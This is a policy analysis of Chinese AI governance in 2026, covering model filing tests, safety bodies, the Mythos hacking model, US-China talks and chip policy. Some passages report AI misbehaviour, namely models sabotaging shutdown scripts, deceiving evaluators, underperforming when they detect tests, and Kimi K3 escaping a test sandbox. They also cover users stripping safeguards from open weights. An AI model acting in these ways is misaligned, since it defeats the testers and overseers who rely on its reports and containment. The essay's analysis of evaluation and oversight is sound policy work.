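Other officials have put different dangers first. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) describes a September essay in which Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, set out six categories of AI risk, starting with political security. He warned that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could cause unrest. Channing Lee thinks the main argument in China is between control and speed, while Americans argue about safety and speed. She says some Chinese officials and scientists worry about frontier risks but have far less institutional power than the security and industrial agencies. Before this summer's incidents, AI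 Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank had accepted that highly capable AI could escape control, but gave the risk medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

In May a speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that China's leaders had opened AI safety for discussion but had not made up their minds about it. The evidence has shifted somewhat since then. Version 3.0 describes sabotaged shutdown scripts and models that deceive evaluators, which shows that its drafters understand the technical problem. Some of this has probably reached Xi's advisers, but it is still unknown whether any top leader would delay an important Chinese model because of these risks.

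### The safety association

In early 2025, leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at an international AI summit in Paris. AI Safety in China (2025) reported that the institutions presented it as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The comparison is a little misleading because CnAISDA began with prominent experts rather than a regulator, as the title of *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) suggests.

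CnAISDA can bring Chinese experts together, advise officials and give foreign institutes someone to talk to. It has no known role in filing and no known power to demand a model from a company or stop a launch. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that a new China-led world AI organisation would replace CnAISDA as the country's main body for international work on AI safety. That organisation was founded in Shanghai in July 2026.

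### Could the filing tests cover dangerous capabilities?

The filing process may already give China much of what it needs to test frontier models. Officials could add a hacking exercise or questions about nerve agents to the examination, possibly without a new law, since they developed the current rounds of testing without one. China could then have compulsory safety testing sooner than a country that has to build a licensing system from nothing.

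China has begun some preparations for these risks. In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The vice-chairs come from the cybersecurity emergency team, a police research institute, a state security-testing centre and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. At the first meeting, Zhou called on the group to anticipate frontier risks. In February, CAICT had expanded its own safety tests to include deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields.

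But adding questions would be easier than testing for dangerous capability. The filing tests reward a model that refuses, and a developer can train a model to refuse questions about nerve agents without removing its knowledge of them. If the developer then publishes the weights, users can train the model to stop refusing. TC260 acknowledges this in version 3.0, noting that people can strip the safeguards from open-source models and that nobody can then repair every copy. A test of dangerous capability has to find out what the model can do without its safeguards, which is nearly the opposite of what the CAC's testers do now.

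A model may also hide what it can do. According to version 3.0, some models have performed worse when they noticed a test, so a low score could mean either that a model is harmless or that it recognised the test. To tell which, testers need more than the ordinary accounts that companies open for officials today. They would want to retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities, read its reasoning and compare versions from different stages of training.

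They would also need a secure test environment. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around one built by the British AI Security Institute. A provincial CAC office that ran the same test with less preparation could cause the kind of accident that testing is meant to prevent.

China has people who can do this work, but most of them work outside the CAC. Concordia AI runs its own risk-monitoring platform. According to AI Safety in China's summary of the platform's results for the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. CAICT has a long record of testing, but the results it published in 2025 covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models. Its first results for 2026 were about agents on phones and other devices, and it has not made clear when it will test systematically for the new frontier risks. In January,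 CAICT (2026) wrote in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* that safety testing was getting harder and that older management methods fit AI poorly.

Foreign test results could help, but Chinese officials are wary of them. At the September press conference, Wang Lihong accused unnamed countries of producing false test reports to smear other nations' models. After taking that position in public, a regulator will find it awkward to hold back a Chinese model because of a British or American finding.

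Regulators would also have to decide which test results should stop a launch. On the 32-step simulated network attack, for example, they would have to decide whether a model was too dangerous if it reached step 20 or only if it reached step 32, and whether the developer then had to retrain the model or just keep its weights private. They would also need a rule for choosing which models to examine. About 500 services completed filing in the first ten months of 2026, far too many to give each one weeks of expert testing, and most of them are far from the frontier. The six priorities that TC260 published in April 2026 included agent safety and the grading of AI applications, but not a threshold for dangerous capabilities.

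The hardest gap to close is that companies file their models only after training them. A test at that stage can protect the public from a dangerous chatbot, but not from a model that has already copied itself out of the lab or written flawed code for its successor. To prevent that, officials would have to know about large training runs in advance and examine the models during training. The golden shares and the power to summon managers might give them access, but no current rule requires a company to report a training run.

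Support from Xi would not fill these gaps by itself. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* argues that leaders' endorsement of the talks between China and the United States achieves little without agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise the next steps. The same is true inside China, where the CAC has the authority to block a launch, but most of the skilled testers work elsewhere and nobody has published a threshold.

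A province or city could try out such tests before the central government does. *AI Policy in China*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, identifies six provincial-level governments with policies on large models, including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong. These policies mainly aim to promote development, but they include provisions on safety testing. The central government often adopts local policies that work. Shanghai would be an obvious first choice because Zhou's laboratory is there, but local officials would have to impose the tests on the same companies they are trying to attract.

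## Whether Beijing is pushing for the frontier or for wide use

How willing officials are to hold back a powerful model depends partly on what they want AI for. If they mainly want factories, hospitals and offices to use it, a model a few months behind the best American one will usually do, and slower work on its successor matters little. Every month of delay is a setback if they want the most capable models in the world. Chinese plans include both aims, but almost all the numbers in them are about how widely AI is used.

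### What the plans ask for

The main policy on use is AI Plus, which the State Council (2025) published on 26 August. It covers six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The State Council wants the penetration rate of "smart terminals" and AI agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Smart terminals include AI phones and computers, connected cars, home appliances and wearable devices.

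It is unclear what these percentages measure. If a phone with a built-in assistant counts, China could meet the 2027 target without much change in how people work. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, an essay on Chinese industrial policy, treats the figures as rates of integration in the six fields, which would be far harder to meet. But the State Council applied them only to devices and agents.

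The State Council set no numerical target for the capability of Chinese models and no date for overtaking American ones. It does want research on new model architectures, more efficient training and better handling of complex tasks, and it supports very large computing clusters. A manufacturing plan that the industry ministry and other agencies issued in January 2026 is also mostly about use. American Affairs lists the plan's goals for 2027 as three to five general-purpose industrial models at work in manufacturing, 1,000 industrial agents and 500 demonstration projects.

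China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, on 12 March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). The previous plan treated AI mainly as a field of frontier science. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) describes the new one as centred on putting AI to productive use, with much of its wording close to that of AI Plus. The new plan gives figures for other technologies, including 500,000 base stations for an upgraded form of 5G and about 110 gigawatts of nuclear power, but none for the capability of AI models.

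They did mention "exploring pathways" towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can outperform human experts at nearly everything. AI Safety in China considers this wording deliberately cautious. It also points out that the Chinese term can mean "general artificial intelligence", without all the connotations of the English one.

Xi's remarks could support either aim. On 20 January 2026 he called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation", according to Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026). That belief could be a reason to build the best models or to get good ones into every factory. At a Politburo session in April 2025 he had stressed the importance of achieving superiority in AI, but he also told officials to be "strongly oriented toward applications", a phrase that made the headline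 of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Premier Li Qiang also called for both innovation and application in February 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026).

### The dispute over Beijing's aims

Many specialists think that Beijing's real policy is diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy, and that officials have little interest in AGI. Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, says in Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) that Beijing sees AI as a general-purpose technology, "not a 'god-in-a-box'". He compares it to electricity or the car, which do a lot of good and can be managed through regulation.

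*AI Superpowers*, a 2018 book by the entrepreneur Kai-Fu Lee, contains an influential version of this idea, according to American Affairs. Lee argued that after a breakthrough, the advantage passes from a few elite researchers to the many engineers who find uses for it. He thought AGI was decades or centuries away. Others in China expect AGI to come from "embodied AI", such as robots and self-driving cars that learn from the physical world, rather than from ever larger language models.

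The best evidence that Beijing is pushing for wide use is what officials count and pay for. Local governments offer rewards on top of the national targets. Hangzhou, the home of DeepSeek and Alibaba, pays a company 1 million yuan for making a model open source and 5 million for a product with uses in manufacturing or heavy industry. An official whose career depends on adoption figures has little reason to press a lab for a more capable model.

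People who think China is racing for the frontier can point to the chief executives of Moonshot and Zhipu. According to American Affairs, both have said their mission is to reach AGI by scaling up language models, which means training larger models with more data and computing power. They can also point to state funding, including a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) and the Bank of China's plan to provide 1 trillion yuan. Daily Sabah's *China unveils five-year plan to 'dominate' AI, tech race* (2026) reads the Five-Year Plan as treating technological dominance as a core goal of national security.

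This evidence is weaker than it looks. The founders were describing their own goals, which may not be Beijing's. The Bank of China's money is for the whole industry, from chips to applications, and data centres can be used to serve customers as well as to train models. American Affairs concludes that the central government hasn't settled on one approach and is letting several develop. This seems right, and it fits the plans better than the view that Beijing has chosen either the frontier or wide use.

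The state doesn't need to push companies towards the frontier if their founders are already heading there. The prospects for restraint depend less on whether the state is pushing than on whether anyone in government would object if the companies slowed down. Judging by the published plans, few officials would miss a target if Kimi's next version came out six months late. Some would, because adoption depends on capability up to a point. An agent that makes a serious mistake every twenty steps can't run a purchasing department, even with city subsidies.

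A policy of wide use may take some pressure off the training of new models, but it creates its own safety problem by giving ministries and cities a reason to install agents before anyone has found their faults. The State Council wants better systems for trial and error in AI applications, which could help if officials start with small trials. If they instead roll out the same agent across hundreds of offices to meet a target for 2027, an undiscovered fault will be in all of those offices.

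The clearest evidence of Beijing's priority would be how officials ration computing power. Advanced chips are scarce in China, and those tied up in a huge training run can't serve users. It would be strong evidence of a push for the frontier if the central government concentrated chips in one or two labs for training, whereas the diffusion view would gain support if it continued to spread them across cities and industries. More spending on data centres would fit either view, but a dated target for model capability would suggest a push for the frontier, as would official pressure on a lab that had plenty of customers but was falling behind Anthropic.

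### Mythos and the calls for a Chinese equivalent

The strongest recent pressure towards the frontier came from an American model. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding software flaws that let attackers in. One flaw it found had been in the video library FFmpeg for 16 years. Anthropic decided not to release the model to the general public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave a limited version for defensive work to Apple, Microsoft, Google and other large organisations, none of them Chinese companies.

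Analysts in China at the consulting firm IDC saw two problems with this, according to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of Chinese reactions. Glasswing's members would improve their security tools faster than Chinese companies could. Chinese banks, hospitals and energy companies, which run much of the open-source software in which Mythos had found serious flaws, would also have to find and repair those flaws on their own.

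The second worry is a little overstated, because once the maintainers of an open-source program publish a fix, Chinese companies can install it like anyone else. But they learn of the flaw later than Glasswing's members do. Attackers can also use a published fix to find the flaw, which puts organisations that are slow to install the fix in more danger than before.

By June, the alarm had turned into a demand for a Chinese equivalent. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China couldn't leave in American hands alone. Zhou also had a commercial interest, since he pitched his own company's system in the same speech (Trivium China, *Zhou Hongyi pitches a “Chinese Mythos”*, 2026).

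At the end of that month, *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model* (Mallett, 2026) described a new Chinese model as a rival to Mythos at finding vulnerabilities. But finding a vulnerability is only the start of an attack. Kimi K3, for example, never took full control of a target in the British and American tests.

OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi* cites an August Bloomberg report, based on anonymous sources, that officials in Beijing also feared the United States could use Mythos and similar models against China. The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons*, drawing on the same report, adds that officials were considering countermeasures and asking why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes. The Next Web mentions that Washington suspected Chinese firms of distillation, which was a good reason for Anthropic to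 keep them out.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, made the worry public in his September essay on AI risks. He named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, but didn't claim that anyone had used either against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Around the same time, a small team of programmers in California said it had used AI to build a worm (a program that spreads by itself) that could compromise millions of accounts on the Chinese app WeChat.

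Fear of AI-enabled hacking can turn a policy of wide use into a push for the frontier, because in hacking it matters who has the better model. A factory that sorts parts with a decent model loses nothing when someone in California gets a better one, but a bank is less secure if that better model can find holes in its software that the bank's own model misses.

AI Plus makes this problem bigger. As China installs more agents and connected devices, attackers have more targets, and a few months' lag in defensive AI could do more damage. Success in spreading AI could therefore lead Beijing to want the best models, even if it had been content with good-enough ones.

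A Chinese lab that wanted to match Mythos's hacking skills might need more than a specialised security model. Anthropic said that some of those skills came from general improvements to Mythos, without deliberate training. If that is right, the lab might have to build a better general model, which could bring other dangers, including loss of control.

Officials could respond to this fear without a frontier model. They could order companies to install fixes faster, keep agents away from power grids and hospital records, or slow the adoption of agents altogether. These measures would improve security, though some would conflict with the targets for 2027. So far there seems to be no published plan that tells Chinese labs to match Mythos. Zhou's call and Chen's essay show that the demand exists and that a senior official shares the underlying worry, but not that the government has changed its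 priorities.

### The advantage of being second

One argument for staying a little behind, despite this pressure, is that a country whose models trail by some months can learn from the leader's experience. It can see which risks turn out to be real, copy the tests that detect them and avoid the fixes that failed. The American lead would then give China time to correct problems without having to slow down.

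Chinese regulators already learn about some AI risks without waiting for an accident in China. The AI Safety Governance Framework's examples of sabotaged shutdown scripts and escapes from test environments came from industry reports. Anthropic's Mythos was another early warning. A month after it was announced, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that Chinese models might be six to twelve months behind it, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*. If so, Beijing had at least half a year to prepare for a Chinese model with similar abilities.

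Whether the advantage is worth anything depends on a simple condition:

time until the danger becomes known + time to respond < lag

Suppose an American lab needs two months to notice and publicly report a dangerous ability in its model, and Chinese regulators need another four to write a test and get companies to use it. If Chinese models trail American ones by eight months, the test is ready two months before a Chinese model has the ability. If they trail by three months, a Chinese model has the ability one month after the warning and three months before the test is ready.

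Chinese models now lag American ones by about three months on broad public tests. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had impressed Silicon Valley by matching Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on agent tasks. Abiri cites a fall in the overall performance gap from nine to two percent in thirteen months, though such percentages don't translate into months of lag. Geopolitechs reports that the top American models scored 79.2 percent on one test of practical programming, and the top Chinese models 78.8 percent.

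Kimi K3 was much further behind in hacking, so Beijing probably had more warning of the danger that alarmed it most than of most others. A lab that closes the gap by training on an American model's answers can quickly pick up that model's abilities without learning how the developer tested it or what went wrong along the way.

The argument also depends on dangers appearing as small failures before large ones. This may be true of careless agents, which delete the wrong files long before they do anything worse. But the argument would not hold if the first clear sign of danger were an AI-driven attack that spread across the world's computers in a day. According to Geopolitechs, American experts in informal talks with Chinese counterparts often make this point, arguing that a catastrophe that began in the United States would quickly reach China.

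China learned about Mythos because Anthropic chose to announce it, but one Chinese writer in ChinaTalk's collection expects labs to become more secretive. Once labs stop selling their best models to the public, the writer argues, followers will struggle even to find out how those models solve problems. Labs may also keep quiet about accidents, which can bring lawsuits and drive away customers.

An official who suspects that a published warning about AI is meant to hold China back may ignore it even if it is true. Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) describes how China dismissed a week of warnings from Silicon Valley about human extinction as "fearmongering". Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP, in a report carried by Gulf News, that China worries that others may use "security" as a tool to restrict its technological development.

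The argument also works only if China is content with second place. Mythos gave Beijing an early warning about AI hacking, but it also made being behind more uncomfortable. If officials respond by pressing labs to catch up, they will shorten the lag that gave them time to prepare.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Mythos probably helped persuade the American and Chinese governments to resume talks on AI. They had held one official dialogue on the subject, in Geneva in May 2024, where the Americans talked about misuse and the Chinese about American restrictions. Official contact on AI safety then largely stalled until April 2026, when an American Treasury official said that AI would be on the agenda of a summit in Beijing. Geopolitechs considers Mythos a very important reason for the change.

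Geopolitechs also suggests a more self-interested American motive. If Washington makes its labs submit models like Mythos for review before release, it would want China to adopt similar checks so that Chinese labs don't catch up during the delay.

The first concrete results came from Xi's state visit to Washington in September. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the two governments agreed on a communication channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

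That name is misleading because Trump, who dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", uses "super intelligence" for the technology in general. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical except that the Chinese one has "AI" where the American one has "SI". The name is therefore no evidence that the two sides agreed to discuss AI far more capable than humans. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) says the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but cites analysts who thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

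Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), and Trump said they had discussed superintelligence, though he didn't define it. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how this would work.

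Xi and Trump remained far apart on regulation. Xi called for cooperation on safety in Shenzhen, while Trump rejected global rules, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump feared such rules would constrain AI. The United States had tightened its limits on advanced AI chips just before the meeting, and the dispute over them was still unresolved afterwards, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

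The two governments have announced no limits on training more capable models. They have not published a shared safety test or a level of danger at which either would stop a lab. When reporters asked Trump in September about American labs' calls for a coordinated slowdown, he said the United States was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way.

A slowdown would also be hard to check. According to Geopolitechs, Chinese experts fear that foreign inspectors would gather intelligence by examining a model's weights or training data. Testing a model only from the outside avoids this problem, but gives the other side much less reason to trust the result. Many Chinese observers also doubt that an American promise would survive Congress or the next president.

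The incident channel could be more useful, because Beijing might learn through it about failures that American labs have not published, and Washington might learn about unpublished failures at Chinese labs. That depends on what the governments count as an incident. If they count only attacks that cross borders, the channel will not cover an agent's escape during a lab's internal test, which is the kind of early warning a follower needs most. Each government can also share only what it knows, and Chinese companies don't have to report their training runs.

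## Self-reliance in chips, subsidies and competition between provinces

The drive for self-reliance affects a developer's schedule mainly through chips. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips running together for weeks, and American companies design the best ones. The US government limits which of these chips China can buy, and the Chinese government limits how many of them Chinese companies can import because it wants those companies to use chips from Huawei and other domestic makers.

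### Two governments ration the same chips

American export controls have restricted sales of advanced Nvidia chips to China since 2022. In 2025 the Trump administration relaxed them to let Nvidia sell the H200, an older chip still very useful for training, to approved Chinese customers. Beijing then imposed limits of its own. By early November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by AsiaOne.

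In July, however, officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Officials wanted them to favour Chinese chips for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) reports that total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, less than half of what the firms had requested. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" without giving up on self-sufficiency. Several large internet companies have since received about 10,000 chips each.

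The firms clearly want more chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost over 6 million yuan on the unofficial market, about three times its price a year earlier.

Washington then tightened its controls again with a rule of 16 November aimed at Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. Overseas data centres serving these companies must now identify their end users, according to Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia said a day later it was no longer shipping chips of the H200's generation to China, where it had sold $2.4 billion worth in the third quarter. Chinese labs' lack of the newest chips can therefore be attributed to Washington, and their lack of H200s mostly to Beijing.

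### DeepSeek's failed training run

DeepSeek's R2 is the clearest case of Beijing's chip policy slowing a frontier model. After R1 succeeded in January 2025, regulators encouraged the company to switch from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's Ascend processors. DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run on them, even with Huawei engineers on site, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's for inference. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek’s next AI model delayed by attempt to use Chinese chips*, also citing the Financial Times, adds that these problems were the main reason the launch was delayed from May, and that DeepSeek lost ground to its rivals as a result.

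The newspaper relied on anonymous sources, but SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* also attributes a delay in DeepSeek's next generation of models to Huawei chips. The length of the delay is harder to establish. DeepSeek released upgraded versions of V3 during 2025 and previewed its next generation, V4, on 24 April 2026, about eleven months after the date planned for R2, but some of that time was probably spent on ordinary research.

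Regulators seem to have done this without a formal order. A company that depends on officials' goodwill for its filings and chip imports will take their encouragement seriously. The officials presumably didn't want to delay DeepSeek and had overestimated what the chips could do.

### What Huawei's chips can do now

DeepSeek now serves many of its users on Huawei hardware. On 1 December 2026 it published figures for V4.1 Flash, the smaller of its current models, running on Ascend 950 chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the system already handles substantial live traffic and typically starts answering in about a quarter of a second. DeepSeek chose the two-hour period it reported, and most of the text users sent was already cached, which makes such speeds easier to reach. A digest of brokers' notes, CFi.CN's *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地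 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026), puts the Ascend chip's throughput at 33 percent of an unnamed rival's for reading prompts and 42 percent for writing answers.

Inference is easier than training for Huawei's chips, because it often depends more on moving data through memory than on raw calculation. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that one Nvidia GB300 chip does the inference work of about three Huawei Ascend 950s, but the training work of eight to ten. His analysis starts from a leaked talk in which DeepSeek's founder told investors that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham thinks these could plausibly handle DeepSeek's current users and much of its post-training, the later stages of refining a model. He found no proof that DeepSeek had used them for V4's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from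 trillions of words.

Meituan, the delivery company, has gone further. It says it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 domestic chips. The model uses only about 48 billion of its parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), which makes training much cheaper than its size suggests:

calculations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens = 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10²⁵

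Cunningham estimates from this figure that the final run took about 33 days. He finds Meituan's account technically feasible, although the company didn't publish how long the run took or how often chips failed. LongCat performs about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's small, cheap models. Huawei-class chips can therefore support a very large training run, but nobody has yet used them alone to train a model near the frontier.

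Cunningham also estimated how long it would take to pre-train a model like Kimi K3. On 50,000 of Huawei's best Ascend 950s, it would take about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146 depending on failures and efficiency. The same number of GB300s could do it in about five days. But American law bars Chinese labs from buying GB300s, so most of this difference is due to US policy.

The H200 is the fairer comparison for judging Beijing's policy. It has about the same raw speed as the older H100, and Huawei's Ascend 910C reaches roughly three quarters of that on paper. With perfect software, switching from the H200 to the 910C would lengthen a training run by about a third. The delay would be longer for DeepSeek, which trains in a compact number format that the 910C does not support directly. R2 had a worse problem than delay because its training run failed, and extra time alone does not fix an unreliable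 system.

### Seven percent of Colossus 2

Epoch AI used satellite images to estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*). Horinger is one of the largest sites in China, although two others may match or slightly exceed it.

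Cottier and Bye identified the cooling units on and around the buildings and calculated how much heat they could remove, which indicates how much electricity the computers inside can use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Three of these appeared to be running, judging by signs such as moving fans and water vapour. Cottier and Bye inferred which chips were inside from what Huawei had been selling about four months before each building opened. They estimated that there were about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s.

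Each step adds uncertainty, and the 90 percent range runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s. That would put Horinger at 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. The comparison is a weaker guide to the two countries' total capacity, because Horinger holds only about a tenth of the 910Cs that Huawei has sold, and Chinese companies also own Nvidia chips and rent more abroad. The size of a single site matters most for the largest training runs, where thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly.

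The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong have about seven times the raw speed of Horinger, one of Huawei's biggest sites, and about half that of Colossus 2. Beijing is holding these chips back, though it would still need buildings and electricity to use them.

### Slower now, harder to cut off later

This looks like a strange choice for a government that wants to catch up. If its only goal were to build the next model, it would let all the H200s in. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that three million H200s, delivered in 2026, would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

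Beijing wants Chinese labs to use domestic chips because Washington can cut off the supply of American ones, as it has shown several times since 2022. If the labs bought only Nvidia chips, Huawei would also lack customers whose engineers find and fix faults in its products. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes an exchange in which Huawei provides the chips and DeepSeek writes the software that makes them useful for large models. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely primarily on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027. In this sense, R2's failure was one of the setbacks involved in making Huawei's Ascend chips usable.

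The benefit will probably take longer than Beijing would like. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to an AI processor. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's advantage in usable memory will shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories expand, but that its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly three-fold to nine-fold. Horinger will reach only about 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). US restrictions on the machines China needs to make advanced chips could also slow this growth, though they can't shut down chips already running in Inner Mongolia.

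For now, the slowdown is visible but hard to divide between causes. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, and pointed to export controls, still-maturing domestic chips and a crackdown on distillation. Beijing's chip policy accounts for only part of this. Officials have also made the policy less damaging than it was in 2025 by reserving H200s for training and moving inference to Huawei chips. When DeepSeek serves users on Huawei's Ascend chips, for example, it frees Nvidia chips to train the next model.

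### Vouchers, filing rewards and share sales

Beijing restricts foreign chips and pays companies to use domestic ones. National funding, including the 60-billion-yuan AI fund, mostly supports the industry as a whole. City and district governments subsidize developers directly, often with vouchers that cover part of their computing bills. The amounts below come from Sun's *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (2026) and Qian's *China's AI Landscape*.

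| Local government | What it pays for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | Training vouchers, first batch in March 2025 | Nearly 200 million yuan for about 40 firms, at most 10 million each |
| Yizhuang, a development zone in Beijing | 40% of computing costs on domestic chips, 30% on others | 100 million yuan a year, at most 20 million per firm |
| Hangzhou | 30% of computing costs on domestic infrastructure, 20% on other | 250 million yuan a year |
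| Hangzhou | Foundation models above a minimum training size | 50 million yuan |
| Xuhui, a district of Shanghai | Filing a model | 5 million yuan, up from 2 million in 2023 |

Sun argues that this system makes American export controls backfire. When foreign chips are scarce, companies depend more on subsidised domestic ones and adapt their software to them, which makes switching back expensive. This dependence gives companies more reason to do what the state wants. They also look for any other way to improve their models, including distillation, and Washington responds with tighter controls. Sun acknowledges that the cycle would break down if domestic chips became too weak to train competitive models.

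This may describe small companies well, but the vouchers are too small to steer a frontier lab. The average Shenzhen award was about 5 million yuan, less than the price of one H200 server on the unofficial market. In Yizhuang, a firm that spends 67 million yuan a year on computing reaches the 20 million limit even at the lower rate. If the same limit applies to both rates, firms that spend more than this gain nothing extra by choosing domestic chips. DeepSeek is probably also dependent in the way Sun describes, but that dependence comes from the chip shortage and the import approvals.

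Shenzhen's first batch of vouchers was worth about $28 million in total. Frontier labs raise far more than that from investors. Zhipu and MiniMax each raised more than $500 million when they sold shares to the public in Hong Kong on 8 and 9 January 2026. In the summer of 2026, Tech Buzz China, the newsletter that published Cunningham's analysis, reported that Moonshot's latest round had grown to $3.5 billion.

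The listings give both companies money that does not come from a ministry or an American fund, which matters more now that officials discourage American investment. They also expose the companies to pressure from shareholders. A listed company has to report its losses regularly, and investors who bought shares in a fast-growing AI developer won't welcome a six-month delay to test a model. But a listed company also has to disclose serious risks to its business, so outsiders may learn of problems that a private lab could keep secret.

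### What the registry shows about competition

Qian's study is the best public evidence on who is driving Chinese AI development. She analysed more than 6,000 generative AI records from the CAC's registers, running to November 2025, and sorted them by developer, place, date and purpose. One dataset covers models and the services built on them, and the other covers the algorithms that large developers registered for generating text, images, video and sound.

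Private companies have filed most of the models since 2023. State bodies have filed fewer. For example, China Telecom had five models, China Mobile three and Inspur, a computing conglomerate, seven. Universities and local governments mostly built specialised tools, such as a civil-engineering model from Tongji University. Many large private developers also focused on commercial uses, including shopping, entertainment and virtual hosts for live video.

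Development is also concentrated, with Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang accounting for over 80 percent of the entries. Qian links this partly to talent and wealth and partly to subsidies, since dozens of cities in these regions pay between 500,000 and 5 million yuan per filing. She concludes that Chinese AI is closer to a free-for-all than a central plan.

Qian acknowledges that the registers omit most updates, as well as internal and overseas use, so they don't capture the intense competition to improve existing models. The subsidies also make the counts less reliable, because some companies may file a model mainly to collect the reward.

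Counting entries also gives a legal chatbot the same weight as DeepSeek, so the study is good evidence about the industry as a whole but weak evidence about the five or six labs near the frontier. The central government could push two or three labs towards the frontier without changing Qian's totals much. A private company's name on an entry doesn't show that the company acts independently either, since the state can direct firms it doesn't own.

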